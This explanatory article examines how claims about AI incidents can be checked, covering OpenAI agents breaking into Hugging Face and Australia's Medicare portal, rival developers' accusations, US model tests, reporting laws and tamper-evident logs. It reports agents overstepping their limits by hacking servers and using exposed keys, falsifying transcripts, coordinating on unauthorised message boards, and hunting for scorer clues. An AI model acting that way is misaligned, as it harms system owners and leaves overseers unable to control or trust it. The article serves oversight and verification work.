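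Hugging Face had a record that did not come from OpenAI. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, while OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike. Dubach reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. The agents had reached five customer datasets that seemed related to benchmarks, as well as internal credentials, a database, computer clusters and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released, but this does not prove that the agents saw nothing else.

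The two companies could see different parts of the attack. Hugging Face could see what arrived at its servers but not why. An investigator with only its records would see agents opening datasets related to a benchmark and might reasonably conclude that they were stealing the answers. METR reached a different explanation by reading the agents' reasoning. Many of the agents already knew how to produce the answers, or were confident that their task was impossible, and mainly wanted clues about the scorer. Hugging Face did not have this reasoning in late July. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces.

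Hugging Face says it cut off the agents on 13 July, and the transcripts support this. That corroborates the date better than a match between two of OpenAI's own files would. Hugging Face could also search its list of users to check OpenAI's statement that it had not seen any agent successfully create an account there.

METR's two main sources, the transcripts and the board, came from OpenAI. A stronger test of completeness would start from Hugging Face's record. An investigator could pick 100 of the 17,600 actions at random and look for each one in the transcripts. If agents that never used the board had carried out 5% of the actions, the sample would have about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of those agents' actions. METR's own tracing test could not have found any of them.

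Hugging Face also has a stake in the evidence it supplies. In the post where he asked for the traces, Delangue also asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for cyber defence, and a company that has been hacked may want to make its defences look better than they were. But Hugging Face and OpenAI had opposing interests in several of the facts, so anything they both reported deserves extra weight.

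### Objections to the investigation

Most critics blamed OpenAI's terms more than the researchers. The Indian Express wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms" and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack. This is a fair description of the data, though the formal period was longer than a week. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". They pointed out that OpenAI had missed several chances to notice the agents' activity, and that one of its internal teams had already seen an agent using a message board in late May.

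The choice of dates is probably the most serious of these problems. OpenAI has said that its agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. OpenAI's 38-page report covers the whole two months, though The Indian Express found it less detailed. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. Outsiders therefore have a careful account of one week from METR, but must rely mainly on OpenAI's claims about the weeks when its staff could have stopped the agents.

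METR praised OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". In a thread archived by The Code, one of the investigators said they had no strong reason to expect the AI systems they used to sabotage the work. The investigator thought they had worked out the overall story and had a fairly good general picture of how the agents reasoned, but expected such investigations to become harder.

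This seems about right for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. The errors that the researchers caught look like carelessness and gullibility, and they couldn't have got through the material in the time available without AI. But the defence depends on a judgement about one model. Investigators who suspect that the agents they are studying would protect each other can't trust another copy of the same model to report on the evidence.

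Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their proposal for a federal body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes. That board can compel evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. A similar body for AI could have chosen its own dates, asked about training and perhaps required OpenAI to let it run the encrypted model. It would still have needed a reliable way to read 1,300 very long transcripts, some of which the agents had falsified.

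## Accusations against rival developers and foreign states

OpenAI had some reason to make its agents' attack on Hugging Face look less serious. An organisation that accuses a rival has the opposite incentive, because it benefits when the rival looks bad. In 2025 and 2026, American developers and agencies claimed that Chinese hackers had used an American model for espionage, that Chinese developers had copied American models, and that Chinese models were weaker and less secure.

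An accuser who describes an event correctly may still blame the wrong party. *Attribution* means connecting an event to a particular person, company or state, and it needs its own evidence. Suppose investigators are 90% sure which group carried out a cyberattack and, if they are right, 70% sure that the group works for a government. They should then be only 63% sure that this group attacked on the government's behalf, even if they have a perfect record of the attack. An accuser who is right about both the event and who was responsible may still leave out facts that would change how readers see the event.

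### An espionage campaign run with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected people using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic said it had confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

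The report describes each stage of the attack but names no victims. It also contains no *indicators of compromise*, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Security researchers objected that defenders couldn't use the report to find the same attackers and that outsiders couldn't confirm its claims. Some also doubted that an AI system had worked as independently as the report described.

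The best-supported claim is that the attack happened. Anthropic had the attackers' requests and Claude's answers, and admitting that its product had helped them was embarrassing, although the report also advertised Claude's abilities and its value for defence. But Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes made up results. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A log of Claude reporting a break-in is therefore weak evidence that the break-in occurred until someone checks the victim's systems. The report does not explain how Anthropic confirmed the intrusions.

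Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, judging from the speed, volume and pattern of its activity. But the company could see only what people did with Claude. If its logs showed 90 tasks by Claude and 10 by humans, but the operators did another 50 by hand on other computers, Claude's true share would be 60%. Evidence of the true share might be on the operators' own computers, but Anthropic did not have them.

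The report gives readers the least evidence for its attribution, because it offers no reason for blaming a Chinese state group. The attackers relied mostly on open-source tools, which many groups share, so the tools would be little help in identifying them. Anthropic may have had good evidence that it did not publish. China's government routinely denies sponsoring cyberattacks, but such a general denial is weak evidence, as in the Niger case. Since Anthropic named no person or agency, nobody in particular could offer a specific defence.

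There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Victims may not want publicity, published indicators would show the attackers which habits to change, and the attribution might depend on a partner's confidential source. Anthropic said it had informed authorities, industry partners and, where appropriate, affected organisations. Some of these recipients could presumably check parts of Anthropic's account, but the report doesn't say whether any did.

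### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges.

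| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic said connected the traffic to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests, which led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to the requests, which matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Data attached to the requests, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

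This attribution is much more specific than the one in the espionage report. Anthropic also said that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But Anthropic published only descriptions of its evidence and one approximate example of a prompt, not the account records, so it overstated what it had shared when it said it was making "the evidence available to everyone".

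The total depends on how strictly Anthropic assigned requests to developers. Some of the traffic came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a model learned from them. DeepSeek has said that it used about 800,000 examples in one stage of training its R1 model, so 150,000 good answers could matter to a model of that kind. Showing that they did would require DeepSeek's training data or a careful experiment. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the Chinese developers' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, which may be correct but can't be established from a list of accounts. It used this claim to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which it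 already supported.

OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The News quotes OpenAI's claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions by using third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the memo described this as an effort to "free-ride" on American developers' work. The quoted passages don't include the number of answers collected.

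DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters about the memo, and none of the three developers had publicly answered Anthropic when TechInformed published its article, according to that article. Silence is at most weak evidence of guilt, since a company may prefer not to discuss its training methods. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes an earlier disclosure in which DeepSeek said it had trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek said that some of this material contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not intentionally added such answers in the final phase of that training. Both this statement and the accusations could be true, because DeepSeek could have used copied answers in later training or in other models.

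The disclosure also shows that outsiders cannot settle the matter by questioning DeepSeek's published models, because a model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned this from copied answers or from public web pages.

People disagree about how wrong the mass querying was, even if it happened as described. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. An auditor can establish that a developer broke a service's terms of use without deciding whether that was theft.

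### The same claim in government documents

The White House said in an April 2026 memo that the government had "information indicating" that mostly Chinese organisations were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. President Donald Trump was about to visit Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

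In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies, the three Anthropic had accused plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Its attribution section lists the American models each company copied, but does not explain how the agencies linked the traffic to the companies or why they concluded that the government likely knew.

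One part of the advisory conflicts with public release dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. The original R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or given the wrong period. The mistake is a good reason to ask for the records behind the list, but it doesn't rule out copying by DeepSeek.

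The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it excludes the cost of copied data. DeepSeek's technical report had said that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. Some of the confusion therefore came from people who quoted the number without this qualification.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report, which found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees had obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about why American companies use Chinese models. The foreword cites federal investigations as evidence of the copying. The committees also consulted American AI developers, received classified briefings and reviewed the September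 advisory.

Like the reports based on the Niger letters, these documents may share an origin, in this case the developers' private logs. They may also contain independent evidence, since the NSA collects foreign communications and each American developer keeps its own logs. Readers cannot tell how much of the evidence is independent. Even so, an article in Just Security said it was "now clear" that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, and cited the developers' accusations as support.

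### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The US administration's AI plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test advanced Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

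Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI works for his department, so its supervisor had a stake in its findings. But DeepSeek's models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them, so a sceptic with enough computing power can repeat the public tests without CAISI's permission.

Attribution is also easier here because CAISI tested DeepSeek's published files on its own machines, where no middleman could have changed the answers. In later evaluations, it reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it had set the models up properly.

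The main dispute is over which tests to use. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 roughly level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI said it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results.

| Benchmark | Type | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
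| GPQA Diamond, science questions | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | Public | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking puzzles | Public | 71% | 32%, estimated from a sample |
| PortBench, translating programs | Private | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning | Not public | 79% | 46% |

Critics correctly objected that nobody could reproduce the overall result, because some of the benchmarks were secret. But the largest gap in the table comes from a public benchmark, and anyone who doubts that gap can run all the benchmark's hacking puzzles instead of a sample. Secret questions are also useful, because a developer can't train its model on them. CAISI could make them easier to trust by letting another institute run them, or by publishing them once it no longer needs them.

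The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and cited an independent index in which the gap between the US and China had stayed roughly constant instead of widening. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models, including V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). These estimates all show a gap, but they differ on its size and whether it is widening.

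CAISI has also published findings that the US government probably did not want. In 2025 it reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its American rival on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried hijacked the Chinese model. For the mathematics tests, CAISI also used a special prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

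One choice in that assessment did favour the American models. CAISI switched off their external safety filters when measuring their capabilities, but switched them on when measuring their resistance to misuse. GLM-5.2 had no such filters in either test. Each setting makes sense for its own test, but no ordinary customer can get an American model that achieves both sets of results. CAISI disclosed the settings, so readers can allow for them.

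Other researchers may also be able to repeat only half of a comparison. In July 2026, British and American testers gave Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Other researchers can download Kimi K3 and test it again, but they cannot retest the American models because the testers did not say which ones they tested.

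### What a verifier could ask the accuser for

Outsiders can't download private logs, so claims based on them need a different kind of check. A verifier could promise confidentiality and ask Anthropic for a random sample of the 16 million exchanges, with the account and payment records behind each one. If 1% of the exchanges came from someone other than the three developers, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The verifier should also ask for suspicious accounts that Anthropic chose not to attribute to the three developers, to see how it decided.

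This tests Anthropic's judgement but not its logs. To test the logs, the verifier needs records from someone else. Some of the traffic went through cloud companies, which could confirm when particular requests arrived. In the espionage case, the verifier could pick break-in attempts from Anthropic's logs and ask the targets or their network providers whether their own logs show the same attempts at the same times. A match would be good evidence that the attack happened, but it would not identify the attacker's employer.

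The September advisory recommends a defence that could also produce better evidence. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains that developers can subtly change their answers to suspected copiers. A developer could put harmless but unusual details into those answers and give a list of them to an outside body. If the suspected copier later released an open-weight model, anyone could ask it the same questions. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of producing each of 20 such details, independently of the others, it would produce five or more only about once in 730,000 tries. Five or more matches would therefore show that the new model had learned from the altered answers, but its developer might have bought them from a reseller without knowing their origin.

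Secretly altered answers could also mislead auditors. An auditor who uses unannounced accounts to check which model a company serves may send thousands of similar questions, as someone trying to copy the model would. If this triggers the company's defences, she might receive altered answers or a weaker model and wrongly conclude that ordinary customers get the same. She should ask the company afterwards whether its systems flagged her accounts.

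The verifier should hear from the accused before reaching a conclusion. DeepSeek could respond much more usefully to a list of dates, accounts and employees than to a total of 150,000 exchanges, and it could show the verifier where its training data came from. Anthropic could supply such a list without revealing every method it uses to detect copying. If Anthropic will not show the accused even that list, the verifier should give less weight to any failure to answer, as with the documents that Iran could view but not copy.

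## Incident reports required by law

A developer that reports its own incident has little reason to exaggerate, but it may wait too long or leave things out. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by the Australian government. The government learned of this in September, when OpenAI told it.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. According to the company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding the answer. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the server behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without an account or password. Medicare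 is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the service publishes spending and prescription totals.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of old agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office first heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

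Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before telling anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

### What Australia could check

Services Australia tested OpenAI's description of the vulnerability on its own server, and could also search its logs for the agent's requests. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But, as with the attack on Hugging Face, only OpenAI had the agent's instructions and transcripts, which could explain its actions. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible,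 said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent was doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September (WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*).

OpenAI's account also changed. On 10 September, it said by email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, but its statement of 29 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company was still reviewing its records, so the error may have been an honest one. It was still potentially harmful, because an agency that thinks nobody has taken its passwords has less reason to change them.

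The government's early reassurance was also too strong. When it announced the breach on 24 September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contacts with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system connected with Victoria's health department. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the system's information should have been accessible. Agents had also tried and failed to bypass access controls at a national health statistics institute.

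These embarrassing admissions are more persuasive than OpenAI's denials. The most important denial was that the agent had not seen any patient's records. The government could check this one itself, because it knew what it had stored on the portal.

In November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident, but not the review's findings. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested the findings were withheld for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of OpenAI's account the investigators confirmed from Australian records.

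Anthropic told the October hearing that it had looked for unauthorised contact between its models and Australian government systems and found none. This claim is even harder to check. Services Australia had missed a break-in for about 12 weeks, so a lack of alarms in government systems would only weakly support Anthropic's claim.

### Which incidents developers must report

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide whether to notify the government, as The Standard reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. California, New York and the European Union have made some reports compulsory. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the part of the EU AI Act that covers the most powerful general-purpose models.

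| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
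| Main recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |

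All frontier developers must report under SB 53, but its fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

OpenAI's notice came 29 days after its staff had documented the incident, so it would have missed the Californian and New York deadlines. But SB 53 probably would not have required a report at all. It covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
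- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

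Nobody was hurt in the Medicare incident, and OpenAI's published account does not describe the agent deceiving the company. New York's law closely follows California's definitions. The European position is less clear because the voluntary code includes serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act regulates models placed on the European market, and OpenAI did not intend to release this model.

The AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty has no practical effect yet.

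Australia's review recommended that the government consider a much broader duty, which would include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). Such a duty would cover the Medicare breach. The government accepted the recommendation and plans to introduce a bill in 2027, with a new regulator to enforce it.

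A broad duty could produce a lot of reports. OpenAI has already told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It has also said the industry does "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. But definitions tied to death and injury miss incidents that do little harm and warn of worse ones. The Medicare agent did little damage, but a similar agent with access to a more important server might do a great deal.

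### False statements and accusations from outsiders

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. New York's attorney general will be able to sue developers that make false statements or fail to report.

The AI Act deals more directly with providers that supply evidence selectively. The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A provider can therefore break the law even if every document it hands over is genuine, if it leaves out others the Commission asked for. The rule helps less if the Commission doesn't know what to ask about.

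California also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, and nothing in SB 53 excludes competitors. The report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The ban on false statements covers only a developer's statements about its own models and practices, so SB 53 sets no penalty for a rival that invents an accusation. The state should treat such a report as a reason to look for evidence, as the IAEA did with the satellite pictures of North Korea.

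SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a developer's logs or inspect its systems, though California's attorney general can use general investigative powers to subpoena records. The European Commission has more specific powers to require documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model itself, with access to source code if necessary. In the EU, anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, and companies that build products on a general-purpose model can send the AI Office a reasoned complaint about the model's provider.

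### Who controls what an evaluator publishes

A regulator could learn about incidents from outside auditors as well as from developers. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI evaluators. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that he also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the most advanced developers must have evaluators embedded in their companies. The group was also to consider whether the state should define an adequate audit.

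Even with standards, auditors want to keep their clients. Scholl compares verification organisations with the credit rating agencies that banks paid before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency would not give a bank the rating it wanted, the bank could go to another. Assigning auditors at random would stop this, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition meant to make verification organisations improve. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. I think the loss of competition is worth accepting, because auditors who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient.

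Payment is only part of the problem if the company can also edit the report. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to use evaluators with full editorial control. The developers seem to agree in principle. An opinion article in Financial Express says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by developers, and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence.

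It is harder to settle who decides which findings can be withheld. A developer will often know best which findings would help an attacker, but it can also call an embarrassing finding a security risk. Under METR's agreement on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could remove most kinds of non-public information.

The Financial Express article proposes that evaluators control their technical conclusions, while companies may correct errors and point out dangerous details. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The published version would still contain the conclusion, the reasons for any cuts and a note of any serious disagreement. Readers would at least know that something was missing and why, so this is a good compromise as long as the company does not choose the reviewer.

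SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish when this protects trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A regulator could extend this rule to evaluators' reports, so that an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. This is a good argument against detailed checklists but a less persuasive one against publication rights, since a company that wants a superficial audit benefits most from controlling the report.

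### Whether the fines deter concealment

Suppose a company saves an amount G by hiding an incident. If someone discovers the concealment, which happens with probability p, the company loses that saving and pays a fine F. Concealment then pays on average if

(1 − p) × G > p × F.

The table shows how much a company must save for concealing an incident to be profitable, assuming the highest fine for one violation. The European row is for a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion.

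| Highest fine | If the chance of discovery is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | $111,000 | $1 million |
| New York, later violation, $3 million | $333,000 | $3 million |
| EU, $600 million | $67 million | $600 million |

The American fines look far too small. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to review old records for misaligned behaviour. California's maximum fine for one violation would cover less than two days of that spending. Financial auditors have sometimes faced small penalties too. Scholl notes that the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000.

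The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the effect on a company's relations with governments, which may cost much more than the fine. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the employee who decides whether to report may care more about losing a job or going to prison. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the *Guardian* that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. Australia's review suggested considering both criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

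Raising the chance of discovery also helps deter concealment. In the table, raising it from 10% to 50% has the same effect as making the fine nine times larger. Public reporting channels, whistleblower protection and better logs on the systems that agents attack can all make discovery more likely. For the Medicare portal, the chance of discovery without OpenAI's email seems to have been low, and if so, a large fine for concealment would have added little.

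A developer can also avoid the duty to report without hiding anything. California's 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never examines its old records may never have to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went looking for incidents after the Hugging Face attack. If a law penalizes developers for what they find but doesn't require them to look, they have a reason to stop searching. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to keep track of serious incidents and document them.

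### Honest mistakes in early reports

The strict approach is to fine a developer for every material error in a report, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. This rule is simple to enforce, because the regulator does not have to prove what anyone knew, and it would encourage careful checking. But early reports usually contain errors, so the rule could make reporting more expensive than staying silent. If a prompt report has a 30% chance of containing a material error and the fine is $1 million, an honest developer expects to pay $300,000. A developer that says nothing and has a 10% chance of being caught expects to pay $100,000 under California's maximum fine of $1 million.

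Even a developer that intended to report would have a reason to wait until it was certain. OpenAI gave this reason for its delay in telling Australia. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had since learned it is better to notify people with partial information.

The usual response is to protect early reports. Australia's review suggested safeguards for AI developers that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on its existing "limited use" rules for cyber incidents. Under those rules, an agency that receives a company's voluntary report generally cannot use it to bring civil or regulatory action against that company. Regulators can still collect the same facts in other ways, and the rules do not give immunity from prosecution. Without these limits, a company could avoid the consequences of reckless behaviour by reporting it first.

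The protection should also end if the company knew a statement was false or failed to correct it promptly. The AI Act has a version of this protection for high-risk systems: providers may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith has a similar effect.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia shows how such a rule might work. Under a 72-hour deadline, the 29-day delay would not be protected. The incorrect statement about credentials would be protected if OpenAI's reviewers believed it on 10 September and the company corrected it soon after learning the truth. To decide that, a regulator would need the reviewers' notes from August and September, and a way to confirm that nobody had changed them since.

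## Technical records that a supplier cannot rewrite unnoticed

A regulator who wants to know what OpenAI's reviewers believed on 10 September needs notes that nobody has changed since. Computer scientists have had tools for this for decades, and the simpler ones cost almost nothing. But each tool protects against tampering by only some people, and the company under investigation usually runs the computers that hold the notes. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for forensic records of AI agents, starts from the observation that "the record is produced by the suspects".

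### Fingerprints and chains

In the earlier example, a developer's server logged three occasions when staff switched off a biology filter: ten minutes on Monday, forty minutes on Wednesday and nine hours on Friday. Suppose the server also stores a *hash* beside each line of the log. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a piece of data. Anyone with the data can recompute it, and with a good formula, nobody knows how to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

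Fingerprints catch changes that comparing lengths would miss. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements by Certisyn, a company that verifies published records. Certisyn found 298 web pages whose fingerprints had changed between visits, and 294 of them were the same length as before.

If a manager changes "nine hours" to "nine minutes" and leaves the old fingerprint in place, the line no longer matches its fingerprint. But he can compute a new fingerprint as easily as the server did. He can also delete Friday's line along with its fingerprint, and the other two lines will still match their own fingerprints.

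In a *hash chain*, each fingerprint also covers the one before it. The chain below starts from 1 and uses a toy formula that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number of minutes and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Minutes | Original fingerprint | After someone deletes Wednesday and rebuilds the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 041 | 041 |
| Wednesday | 40 | 311 | (no entry) |
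| Friday | 540 | 181 | 811 |

If the manager deletes Wednesday's line but doesn't change Friday's fingerprint, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 811 instead of the 181 in the log. She will also notice if he changes an entry or swaps two of them. A forger could easily find other entries that produce the same three-digit fingerprint, but SHA-256, a widely used real formula, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results.

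A chain that only the supplier holds catches careless edits, but the supplier can still remove entries unnoticed. The manager can cut off the last entry, because Monday and Wednesday still form a valid chain. He can also delete any other entry and recompute every fingerprint after it, which takes a laptop seconds even for a million entries. The rebuilt log, 041 followed by 811, passes every check the auditor can make on it.

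### A witness outside the company

If an external witness had stored "three entries, latest fingerprint 181" on Friday night, the rebuilt log would not match that record, because the manager could not delete or change any of the three entries without altering the count or fingerprint.

The witness needs only those two numbers, not the log, so the developer gives away no secrets. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a free software package by Brian Kuan that builds this kind of chain inside an AI agent, with a line for each tool call, model call, use of data or approval. Kuan hopes to fund the work by running a witness service. A witness that developers pay might be tempted to please them, but a developer can also send the two numbers to its customers, its insurer and a regulator. It would then have to corrupt all of them to rewrite the log unnoticed.

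Auditors often need to check one entry without reading the rest of the log. A developer can allow this by arranging the fingerprints in a *Merkle tree*, which combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint covers the whole log. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the developer supplies the entry and about 20 fingerprints. Public logs of the certificates that identify websites already use this method.

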